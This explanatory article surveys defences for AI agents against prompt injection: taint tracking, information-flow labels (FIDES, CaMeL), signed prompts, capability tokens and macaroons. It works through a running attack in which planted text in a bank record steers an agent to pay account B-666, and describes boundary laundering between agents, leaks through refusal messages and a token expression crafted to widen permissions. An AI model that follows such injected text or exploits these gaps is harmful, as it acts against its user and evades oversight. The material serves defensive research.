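score(i, o) ≈ Σ over h, l of | A(h,l,i,o) · ∂L(o)/∂A(h,l,i,o) |

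A is the weight that attention head h in layer l gives to input token i, and L(o) measures how unexpected the output token is. The score estimates how much L(o) would change if token i were missing. A small neural network uses the scores for each region to give a yes-or-no answer. After training on data from 40 AgentDojo cases, it was right 81 per cent of the time on test data.

Computing the scores requires access to a model's internals, which GPT-4o doesn't provide, so a small open model processes the same text instead. The scores therefore show what would influence the small model, not necessarily what influenced GPT-4o. In an early test with a different small model, 14 per cent of the scores for relevant inputs were below 0.2 when GPT-4o had made the calls, compared with 44 per cent when Claude had made them. The substitute may be a poor guide to what influences some models.

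On AgentDojo's 629 attacked cases with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one case, it didn't track a possible injection because the text was labelled as the user's own. Compared with no defence, utility under attack fell by less than 1 per cent with the language-model judge and by 3 per cent with attention scores. Without attacks, it fell by 10 per cent with the judge and 7.4 per cent with attention scores. Utility fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22 and 33 per cent respectively, because many of them require the agent to act on untrusted web pages. RTBAS skipped suspicious calls in these tests instead of asking a user about them, so utility in real use might be higher.

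Error rates for the screeners come from a separate set of 37 hand-made tasks involving private data, in which the system had to decide when to ask for confirmation:

| Method | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask before every call | 29.7% | 0% |
| Never ask, hide all private data | 0% | 51.4% |
| RTBAS with language-model judge | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 16.2% | 10.8% |

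*RTBAS* swaps the definitions of false positives and false negatives, but its analysis uses the terms as this table does. With 37 tasks, 10.8 per cent is four tasks, so the two screeners differ by only three needless requests. A failure to ask does not necessarily mean a leak, since RTBAS may have hidden the data and left the task unfinished.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the label on each call named exactly the right categories of private data. The judge's labels did so about 70 per cent of the time, and the attention method's 57 per cent. Assuming that every call leaks every secret was right 56.7 per cent of the time, so the attention method adds almost nothing by this measure. Even the judge is too unreliable for its answer alone to serve as evidence of what influenced a payment. Either screener also roughly doubles the time per banking task, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 or 9.7.

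### Estimating influence after the run

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), analyses the record of a finished run. It marks data from untrusted sources as "tainted" and tries to trace its influence on sensitive actions, even where the model has summarised the data or stored it in memory. Wang and colleagues classify it as an offline audit. It couldn't have stopped the April payment, but it could help an investigator who suspects the bank records.

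*Ghost in the Agent* compares NeuroTaint with FIDES, a system that labels data and checks tool calls against a policy. According to the paper, FIDES treats a path from source to action as strong evidence of influence, without examining whether the meaning carried over or whether the source affected the model's choice. The comparison includes TaintBench, a new benchmark with 13 families of scenarios. These include copied text, text reworded over several steps, sources that influence the agent's choices without being copied, and data that resurfaces in a later session or another agent.

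The researchers fixed the TaintBench labels before comparing the detectors, so they couldn't adjust the labels to favour NeuroTaint. But the labels are based on whether the attacker's content is supposed to influence the action in each scenario, so planted text that the model ignored in a particular run would still be labelled as an influence. A stricter test would rerun the step without the text and compare the results. One rerun might not be enough, because a model's output can also vary by chance.

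Even a perfect detector would be hard to score. Wang and colleagues point out that one run can have several defensible dependency graphs, because people disagree about whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. They suggest three options, none of which is standard yet: accepting any graph from an agreed set, scoring each link separately, or keeping only the links needed to explain the output.

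### Authenticated prompts and context

Cryptography can't find out what influenced a model, but it can protect the record of what the model received. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, describe such a design, which isn't among the systems in the survey's comparison. Its first part is the authenticated prompt, a signed instruction with a record of its ancestry:

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

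σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K_agent)

Here H is a hash function, ‖ means joining data together, and K_agent is the agent's private key. When the agent derives a new instruction from an earlier one, the new prompt includes details of its parent and of the user's original request, called the root. A checker can then follow the signatures back to the root. Derived prompts can tighten the policy but not loosen it, so any action forbidden at the root stays forbidden.

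In the rent example, "list recent transactions" and "send 900 euros to B-666" would both descend from the user's request. Both would have valid signatures, since the agent signs whatever instruction the model derives, including one an attacker inspired. The signatures prove that the agent issued each instruction while working on the request and that nobody has altered it since. The root policy would have to exclude B-666 to stop the payment. Rajagopalan and Rao also suggest having a language model score how far a derived prompt has drifted from the root, but an attacker might manipulate that model too.

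The second part, authenticated context, protects the agent's stored history. Each history belongs to one user or agent, and nobody else may update it. A sequence number increases with every change, which prevents someone from reusing an old signed request. A hash chain links the updates:

H(n+1) = SHA256( H(n) ‖ σ_invocation ‖ result )

The signature σ_invocation covers the request that led to the update, and the result is the response to that request. A checker can therefore detect a fake bank record that someone inserted later and tell that the agent received the real records before it issued the payment call.

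But the record containing the planted text is real. The bank returned it in response to an authorised request, so it enters the chain with a correct hash. The chain doesn't show that the text is true or that it is safe to act on. It also doesn't identify which earlier result supplied the recipient, because each hash covers the entire history up to that point. The formula includes a signature on the request but no signature by the bank on its answer, so if the log's operator replaced the answer, only a hash kept by an outsider would reveal the change.

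Rajagopalan and Rao report that their full system, which includes further defences, detected all the representative attacks from six categories with no false positives. They tested the system themselves, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends. Independent attackers would test it better, especially the parts that rely on a language model.

### Why refused calls belong in the graph

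A provenance graph that contains only successful calls can miss a leak. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a prompt-injected agent that tries to read a protected password file. The monitor refuses with "permission denied" instead of "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. The agent can then email that fact to the attacker. Nothing from the file entered the context, so a graph of successful data transfers has no link between the file and the email. An attacker who tries many file names this way could learn which resources a company has and how it protects them.

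Chinaei's monitor, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), adds each refused call to the graph and draws a "counterfactual edge" from it to the next tool call, so later policy checks can take the refusal into account. ARM draws this edge based only on the order of the calls. Despite the edge's name, ARM doesn't test what the agent would have done without the refusal. Chinaei acknowledges that this rule may flag harmless calls. It might also miss some harmful ones. If the agent makes an unrelated call before sending the email, the edge leads to the unrelated call, and ARM would need another link from that call to the email.

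Chinaei tested ARM on three prepared scenarios: a leak through a refusal, untrusted data that passed through several calls, and a call that misused fields from mixed sources. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler provenance check blocked none. Evaluating the policy took less than a millisecond. The results show that the simpler check can miss these cases, but three scenarios are too few to estimate how often ARM would catch them or interrupt ordinary work.

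Wang and colleagues leave order in time out of their nine relations because one step can follow another without depending on it. By that standard, a counterfactual edge is a precaution for the monitor, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as proof of cause. The refused call is firmer evidence. If a monitor had blocked the April payment, a log of successful calls would not show B-666 as a recipient, but ARM's graph would show that the agent had tried to pay it.

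## How can labels on data decide whether a tool call may run?

A monitor has to decide whether to allow a payment before the payment tool runs, so it can't spend hours on a provenance graph as an investigator can. Information-flow control gives it a quicker check. Software attaches a short label to each piece of data, computes a label for anything derived from that data, and compares the labels on a tool call with a fixed policy. Computer scientists worked out the method for ordinary programs in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

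### Labels and how they combine

The simplest integrity labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The user's request is T, and a reference text that anyone can write is U. As in RTBAS, anything that combines T and U data is U.

To state this as a general rule, the labels need an order. ℓ1 ⊑ ℓ2 means that ℓ2 is at least as restrictive as ℓ1. So T ⊑ U, since software can safely treat trusted data as untrusted, but the reverse is dangerous. The *join* of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

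T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

Security papers call an ordered set of labels with joins a *lattice*. (Strictly, a lattice needs a second operation too, but FIDES doesn't use it.)

Confidentiality labels can be as simple as "public" and "secret", but a set of permitted readers is more useful. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read the lease, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the bank statement. Only people who may read both documents should see a summary of the two, so the join is the intersection of the sets:

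{Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

A smaller set of permitted readers is more restrictive. If Ben may read the agent's current data but Ana may not, and the agent adds a letter that only Ana and Ben may read, then only Ben may read the combined data.

A system can track both properties with pairs of labels and join each half separately:

(T, {Ana, Ben, Carla}) ⊔ (U, {Ben, Carla, Dev}) = (U, {Ben, Carla})

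A join never makes a label less restrictive, which makes the method safe but also causes its main practical problem. If an agent keeps adding material to its context, the context soon becomes untrusted and hardly anyone may read it.

### The planning loop in FIDES

Costa and colleagues split the program around the model into a planner and a planning loop. The planner keeps the conversation history and chooses the next action, which is to query the model, call a tool or give the final answer. The loop carries out the action and attaches labels as follows:

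1. The loop sends the model the history and the tool descriptions. The model's reply gets the join of all their labels.
2. If the reply is a tool call, the loop checks the labels on the call and its arguments against the policy for that tool.
3. If the call passes, the loop runs the tool. The result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.
4. The planner adds the result to the history, and the cycle starts again.

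Unlike RTBAS, the FIDES loop doesn't estimate which parts of the context influenced the reply, so a bad estimate can't affect its labels. But FIDES still needs correct labels on outside data, which wrapper functions around the tools assign. FIDES treats the user's messages and the tool descriptions as trusted.

FIDES has two basic policies. The integrity policy covers consequential actions such as payments, and requires the call and all its arguments to be labeled T. The confidentiality policy covers calls that send data to someone, and requires every recipient to be among the data's permitted readers. The agent could email the summary of the lease and the bank statement to Ben, but not to Ben and Dev.

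With only the confidentiality policy, planted text could still trigger an email, but the email couldn't reach anyone who isn't allowed to read its contents. If a system enforced only the integrity policy, the agent could send private data to an outsider as long as nothing untrusted had influenced the call. A system can reasonably treat such a call as the user's own decision.

### The rent payment with the bank record in context

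The simplest planner that uses labels adds every tool result to the model's context. In April it would handle the rent request like this:

1. The user types "pay 900 euros to A-100". The context is T.
2. The model calls the tool that lists recent transactions. Reading isn't a consequential action, so the call runs.
3. The bank returns its records. The reference field with the planted text is U, and the planner adds it to the context. The context is now T ⊔ U = U.
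4. The model follows the planted text and issues a payment of 900 euros to B-666. The call and both arguments are U, because the model produced them from an untrusted context.
5. The policy for payments requires T, so the loop refuses the call.

Under this planner the attack fails, but the legitimate payment of the March rent would fail too. If the model had ignored the planted text and issued a payment to A-100, that call would also have been labeled U, even though the user had typed the account number.

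### Hiding data in variables

FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted data out of the context. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares the label on each field with the label on the context. If the field's label is more restrictive, the planner stores the field in its own memory under a variable name and shows the model only the name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the planner replaces it with the stored value and its label just before the policy check.

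The April payment now goes differently from step 3 on:

3. The bank returns its records. The dates and amounts are T and stay visible. The planner stores the reference text in memory and puts a name such as #transactions-0.reference# in its place. The context remains T.
4. The model issues a payment of 900 euros to A-100. The call and both arguments are T.
5. The policy allows the call, and the landlord gets the rent.

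The planted text is still in memory, but the model that issued the payment never received it.

Paying someone is harder when the account number is only in the hidden text, as when the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The model can then make the call with a variable name as the recipient. The call is labeled T, because the user asked for it and the context is clean, but the recipient is labeled U. FIDES can treat the two separately. For example, a policy for sending messages might require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message.

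For payments, the basic integrity policy requires trusted arguments and would refuse the bill. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, however, they used a looser version for the payment tool that checks only the label on the call:

| Payment call | Label on call | Label on recipient | Basic policy | Policy in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To A-100, typed by the user, records hidden | T | T | runs | runs |
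| To an account number held in a variable | T | U | refused | runs |
| To anyone, records in context | U | U | refused | refused |

The looser policy lets the agent pay more bills. It would also allow a payment to B-666 if the user asked the agent to find the landlord's account in the bank records and the attacker's text supplied the number.

### The quarantined model

An agent that only has to pass data along needs just the variable name. To summarise hidden text or find an account number in it, a model has to read it. FIDES uses a *quarantined model* for this, a language model without access to any tools, so planted text can make its answer wrong but can't make it send money. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. The planner sends the quarantined model a question and some variables, then stores the answer in a new variable whose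 label is the join of the labels on all the inputs.

Sometimes the main model needs the answer to choose its next step. It can request that the planner reveal a variable, but this adds the variable's label to the context. If the variable contains untrusted text, the context's label becomes U, and the integrity policy blocks any later payment.

To limit the harm from this, the planner can require an answer that fits a fixed schema, such as true or false, or one item from a list. The software that runs the quarantined model then lets it produce only tokens that fit. FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label, with the types ordered by how much information they can carry:

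bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A bool is a yes-or-no value, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. A policy can allow a payment after the main model has seen an untrusted bool but refuse it after an untrusted string.

In the rent example, the main model's query might be whether the records show that the April rent has already been paid. Planted text could produce a false "yes", which would make the agent skip the payment, or a false "no", which would make it pay twice. But a yes-or-no answer can't contain the number B-666. If the query were which of two landlords in the user's address book to pay, the attacker could get the wrong landlord paid. How much harm a schema prevents therefore depends on how harmful the worst answer it allows would be.

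The type labels also don't record how many untrusted answers a context contains. The join of two bools is a bool, so a context with twenty untrusted yes-or-no answers has the same label as a context with one, although an attacker may have influenced twenty bits instead of one.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues state the guarantee they aim for in terms of *explicit secrecy*, a property from earlier work on ordinary programs. Suppose d1 and d2 are two versions of all the data the tools can reach, which differ only in their secrets. An observer who sees only the public part can't tell them apart, written d1 =L d2. Let g be the combined effect on the data of the tool calls that the agent made. Explicit secrecy requires:

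if d1 =L d2, then g(d1) =L g(d2)

The same calls, run on data that differs only in its secrets, should produce the same public output. An agent that copies a private bank balance to a public web page fails this test, because a different balance would produce a different page.

The definition keeps g fixed, so it doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of calls. If the agent visits a web page about overdrafts only when the balance is below 900 euros, the site's operator can learn something about the balance from the visit, even though the agent copied nothing. The definition also leaves out side channels such as timing.

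A stronger property called non-interference would cover such choices. Costa and colleagues decided against it because it would more or less prohibit an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. They think explicit secrecy is enough to stop most practical prompt injections.

They extend the claim to integrity. The corresponding guarantee would be that untrusted data isn't copied into places that require trusted data. Here too, an attacker can influence the agent's choices without any copying, as with the false "yes" about the April rent.

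The formal argument for FIDES is weaker than "guarantee" suggests. The paper defines explicit secrecy only for confidentiality, assumes a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and does not write out a proof that the planning loop satisfies the definition. The policy check is simple enough to trust without much theory, so an engineer who relies on FIDES should probably worry more about whether the labels and policies are right.

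### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo against an attacker who knows the names of the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES with its policy checks turned off allowed 21, because the model sometimes revealed untrusted variables and then followed the text in them. With the checks on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring counted three, all in the Slack environment, but the researchers rejected them after inspecting them by hand. One of the attacker's goals there counts as achieved when the model attempts a call, even if the policy stops it.

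The zero is partly due to the set-up. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore fit the attacks, but outside a benchmark nobody has a complete list of attacks to work from. Amounts in the bank records, for example, counted as trusted, although a stranger who sends money chooses the amount. In one task, the user asks for a new password if any transaction looks suspicious. The model judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the hidden text. An attacker could presumably trigger this by sending a large sum.

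The payment tool also had the looser policy, which ignores the label on the recipient. The tests left out fixed schemas because few of the tasks needed them, so the results give no evidence about how well schemas work.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the four environments.

| Model and system | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
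| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, no defence | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, labels and checks, nothing hidden | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

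Hiding data gains 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the reasoning model o1, which was better at working with variables. The paper emphasises these gains, but FIDES still scores 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1 than an agent with no defence.

Some of this loss is intended. In about 44 per cent of the banking tasks, the agent has to read something before it can choose its next action, and many of these tasks involve following instructions in a file. Once the model has read the file, the context is labelled U, and FIDES blocks the call to schedule the payment. Other failures were GPT-4o's own mistakes. It mixed up variable names, and in one Slack task it fetched an untrusted list of channels that it didn't need.

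### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, also uses a quarantined model but sets the plan earlier. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and passes untrusted text to the quarantined model. For the rent, the program might be a single line that pays 900 euros to A-100, and nothing in the bank records can add another line.

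CaMeL attaches two tags to every value, one for its sources and one for its permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", but they work like the labels in FIDES and don't grant permission.

FIDES lets the model reveal a variable and change its plan, but doing so makes the context more restrictive. CaMeL's model has to write a program that covers every case in advance. The program can contain branches, and untrusted data can determine which branch runs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this "branch steering". They don't count it as a breach, because the privileged model had already written every branch.

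CaMeL's tags can also miss such an influence. Suppose the user wants the rent to go to a new landlord at A-200 if the records show that the flat has changed hands:

```
payee = "A-100"
if ask_quarantined_model("Has the flat changed hands?", records):
    payee = "A-200"
send_money(payee, 900)
```

If the answer is no, the line inside the branch never runs, so the payee can keep its trusted tag even though an untrusted record determined the result. The old landlord might have planted that record. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit the general criticism to Garby, Gordon and Sands, whose *LLMbda Calculus* (2026) is a formal model of information flow in agents.

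### Checking the plan before it runs

A program written in advance has one advantage that FIDES can't offer, because someone can check all of it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to do this. It converts the program into a diagram of states and possible steps, marks each value as trusted or tainted, and uses a model checker (software that explores every path through such a diagram) to look for violations. One of its rules reads:

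AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires that wherever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. If the checker finds a path that breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the privileged model and asks for a corrected program. A program that reads the landlord's account number from a file would fail the check before the agent opened the file.

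CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of steps, which a check on one call at a time doesn't naturally cover. The researchers wrote seven plans that break such rules for an agent that responds to security alerts, including one that isolates a computer before anyone has approved the isolation. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to express.

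Some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, aren't available before the program runs. CaMeLoT fully reproduces 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo and leaves the rest to CaMeL's run-time checks. It treats any source it can't resolve before the run as tainted, so it may reject a safe plan.

The researchers ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. On 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. On the other 75, the two systems made the same decision 59 times. Seventeen of those decisions were refusals, and because there were no attacks, all of them stopped harmless tasks.

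### Labels lost between agents

Agents that each follow CaMeL's rules can still fail as a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. One read a database, another sent notifications, and an orchestrator instructed both. The user asked them to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. A database entry contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

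The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the entry as untrusted data, and their programs didn't change. But the orchestrator put the summary in its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that instruction as its user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. The rent payment would be vulnerable in the same way if one agent read the bank records and told another in an ordinary sentence whom to pay.

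Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving model reads, and a set of variables, which it doesn't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they pass to the next agent.

The researchers split AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacked cases with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the two CaMeL setups is about nine cases out of 4,745, all with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks weren't designed to exploit the boundary between agents, so a deliberate attacker might succeed more often against separate CaMeL agents. The tests show that attackers couldn't add steps to the plan. They included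 no policies on tool arguments, so an attacker might still be able to change a recipient within the plan.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Better models seem to write plans that anticipate more, but they still can't anticipate everything in a file they haven't read.

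### Over-restriction and human approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that figures like these make labels look worse than they are. They say companies rarely let an undefended agent act freely. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, can read files by itself but asks the user before most other actions. Earlier studies compared a labelled agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that would need a person's approval for every consequential step.

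They therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes without asking anyone, and how often it has to ask during the tasks it completes. An agent with labels has to ask only when a call fails the policy check.

The agent PRUDENTIA adds three things to FIDES. The model receives the policies and the current label on its context, so it can avoid steps that would block it later. Before revealing an untrusted variable, it must explain why this is necessary and list the calls that will follow. It can also ask the user to *endorse* the contents of a variable, which changes their label from U to T. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

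The table gives the results on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Completed without asking, FIDES | Completed without asking, PRUDENTIA | Requests to the user, FIDES | Requests to the user, PRUDENTIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

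With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks without approvals as the undefended agent did with unlimited approvals (72.3 per cent). This is strong evidence against the complaint about over-restriction, at least for capable models. GPT-4o did worse with PRUDENTIA than with FIDES on both measures, so the method seems to need a model that can reason about labels. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA also cost more, at about 3.9 cents per banking task compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES, though the researchers hadn't tried to reduce its cost.

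No people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a user would approve those in a successful task and stop any that came from an attack. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that real users who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. Fewer requests should help, but each endorsement also covers more. If the user endorses the April bank records, the planted text becomes trusted, and a payment to B-666 would pass the policy check without another approval request. A request to approve the payment itself would at least have shown the user the account number.

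## What does a capability token contain, and how is it passed on?

Labels can stop a payment to B-666 because of where the account number came from, but they don't show that anyone permitted a payment to A-100. A capability token can provide that permission. Its issuer writes down what the holder may do and protects the text so that nobody can widen the permission later.

### The fields and the misuse each one prevents

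Suppose the bank issues a token for the April rent. It needs roughly these fields:

| Field | In the rent token | Misuse it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | The bank's token service | An attacker makes up a token |
| Holder | Public key of the payment agent | Someone copies the token and uses it |
| Action | Send payment | The agent changes the account settings |
| Resource | The user's current account | The agent pays from the savings account |
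| Argument limits | Payee A-100, at most 900 euros | Planted text redirects or increases the payment |
| Expiry | 1 April, 18:00 | A token from an old log still works in May |
| Number of uses | 1 | The agent pays the rent twice |
| Parent | Hash of the token it derives from | Someone passes it off as permission for another task |

Real formats leave some of these out. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a token for agents that has no separate field for the resource or the number of uses. An agent with such a token for paying 900 euros to A-100 could pay the rent ten times before the token expires. Niyikiza lists repeated use among the threats the tokens don't cover, and suggests adding rate limits and monitoring.

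A format also needs a rule for arguments that the token doesn't mention. For example, the payment tool might have an optional third argument that makes the payment repeat every week. In Niyikiza's format, if a token limits any of a tool's arguments, the checker refuses calls that include an argument the token doesn't name or leave out one that it names. But if the token lists a tool without any limits, the agent may call it with any arguments.

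### How a macaroon works

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose permissions its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (called "caveats" in the paper) and a single tag computed with a chain of MACs (keyed hashes).

The service that will later receive the requests mints the macaroon. It computes a first tag from the identifier under a secret root key K, then uses each tag as the key for the next restriction:

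t0 = MAC(K, identifier)

t(i) = MAC(t(i−1), restriction i)

It hands over only the last tag.

Suppose the user wants an orchestrating agent to pay the household bills. The bank mints a macaroon for payments to the landlord (A-100) or the electricity company (C-300):

t0 = MAC(K, "token 5512")

t1 = MAC(t0, "action = send payment from current account")

t2 = MAC(t1, "payee in {A-100, C-300}")

t3 = MAC(t2, "amount ≤ 1000")

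t4 = MAC(t3, "time < 1 May")

The orchestrator receives the identifier, the four restrictions and t4. It wants a sub-agent to pay the rent, which takes less authority, so it adds two restrictions:

t5 = MAC(t4, "payee = A-100")

t6 = MAC(t5, "amount ≤ 900")

The sub-agent receives the identifier, all six restrictions and t6, and sends them to the bank with its request. The bank looks up K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with t6. If they match, the bank checks that the request meets every restriction. A payment to B-666 fails because it violates the restriction on payees.

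Suppose planted text persuades the sub-agent to try to remove its limits. If the sub-agent deletes the last restriction and sends t6, the bank's computation ends at t5 and the tags don't match. To pass the check, the sub-agent would need t5, which was the key for making t6, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the key of a secure MAC from its output. The sub-agent can still use t6 as a key to add a restriction, but adding "payee = B-666" wouldn't let it pay B-666, because all restrictions must hold and no payee is both A-100 and B-666.

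These limits hold only if the sub-agent never obtains t4, for example from a shared log. A macaroon is a *bearer credential*, meaning that anyone who has a copy can use it, and the orchestrator's macaroon permits more than the sub-agent's.

### Restrictions that need another service

A restriction can also require a fresh statement from a third party, which Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. The orchestrator could use this to make the rent payment wait for the user's confirmation in an approval app:

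1. The orchestrator picks a new key r. It encrypts r and the condition "user confirms 900 euros to A-100" for the approval service, and encrypts a second copy of r with the macaroon's current tag. It adds both to the macaroon as a restriction.
2. The sub-agent sends the first encrypted message to the approval service, which asks the user.
3. If the user agrees, the service mints a small macaroon with r as its root key. It can add restrictions of its own, such as an expiry in five minutes.
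4. The sub-agent binds the small macaroon to the main one by hashing their tags together, and sends both to the bank.
5. The bank recomputes the main macaroon's tags, uses the right one to decrypt r, and checks the small macaroon with it.

Without step 4, a dishonest service could trick the sub-agent into sending it the confirmation, then reuse the confirmation with another macaroon containing the same restriction. The bank doesn't need a relationship with the approval service, because the two macaroons contain everything the bank needs to check the confirmation.

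### What a macaroon proves to an auditor

As with any MAC, anyone who can check a macaroon could also have made it. Suppose the user disputes a payment to B-666, and the bank produces a macaroon that permits it. An auditor can't check the tag without K. If the bank hands over K, the tag will match, but the bank could have computed it after the dispute began.

The restrictions that agents add have the same problem. The bank can compute t4 from K, so it could have appended "payee = A-100" itself. The finished macaroon doesn't show whether the orchestrator added any restrictions.

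The bank could forge a macaroon, but this doesn't matter when the bank is deciding whether to pay, since it has no reason to deceive itself. Anyone else has to take the bank's word that the macaroon is genuine. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the target service can verify a macaroon, and they outline a public-key variant to avoid this limitation.

### Public-key chains

A public-key chain uses signatures instead of MACs. The issuer writes the orchestrator's public key into the first token and signs it. To delegate, the orchestrator writes a narrower token containing the sub-agent's public key and signs it with its own private key. Anyone who has the issuer's public key can check the first signature, take the orchestrator's public key from that token, and use it to check the second signature. The public keys used for checking can't create signatures, so an auditor can establish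 that the orchestrator's private key signed the 900-euro limit, though not whether someone else also had that key.

Biscuit is an existing token format that extends macaroons with public-key signatures and still lets holders add restrictions offline. Niyikiza points out that its rules use a variant of Datalog, a logic language, so every checker needs software that can evaluate them. Developers also commonly use Biscuit tokens as bearer credentials. When they do, an auditor can verify what the issuer signed but may not be able to tell which agent added a later restriction. This is one reason Niyikiza's format puts a holder's key in every token.

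In a public-key chain, the bank needs the whole chain to check the sub-agent's token, so the sub-agent also holds a copy of the orchestrator's broader token. Macaroons avoid this weakness. Neil Madden, a macaroon advocate, asked on the OAuth mailing list in June 2026 what would stop a recipient from using such a parent token. Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an orchestrator may need to derive several tokens from one, but that using a parent token requires its holder's private key as well as a copy of the token.

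Madden also asked why the proposal didn't use macaroons. Niyikiza answered that the tokens have to cross organisational boundaries, where the checker and the issuer shouldn't have to share a secret. Macaroons also lack a standard, which Madden (2024) listed as one reason not to use them.

### Attenuation as a subset relation

*Attenuation* means deriving a token that permits the same or less. To define it exactly, let C(T) be the set of all calls, including their argument values, that token T permits. Niyikiza requires:

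C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

The orchestrator's set contains a payment of 900 euros to A-100 and one of 450 euros to C-300. The sub-agent's contains only the first. No checker could list every permitted call, so it compares the limits instead:

| Parent's limit | A valid child | An invalid child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount at most 1,000 | At most 900 | At most 1,200, or no maximum |
| Payee is A-100 or C-300 | Payee is A-100 | Payee is A-100 or B-666 |
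| Payee is not B-666 | Payee is neither B-666 nor D-777 | Payee is not D-777 |

Free-form conditions are much harder to compare. The March 2026 version of Niyikiza's draft allowed conditions in a small programming language where && means "and", || means "or", and "and" takes precedence. Suppose the parent's condition is `amount <= 1000`. A malicious agent could derive this one:

`amount <= 1000 && amount <= 900 || payee == "B-666"`

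The child's expression starts with the parent's condition and appears to tighten it, but it permits a payment of any size to B-666. The March version prevented this by requiring brackets around each part. The June version removed such expressions and text patterns from the core format. Anyone who wants to use them must register an extension with a comparison procedure that always finishes and never accepts a child that permits more than its parent.

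This comparison is unnecessary for macaroons because the service checks every accumulated restriction, and a new one can only exclude calls. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) uses a similar idea in a public-key chain. The checker tests a request against the limits of every token in the chain, so a child that leaves out the maximum amount is still subject to its parent's maximum. In Niyikiza's format, the checker would reject that child because a child must limit the same arguments as its parent.

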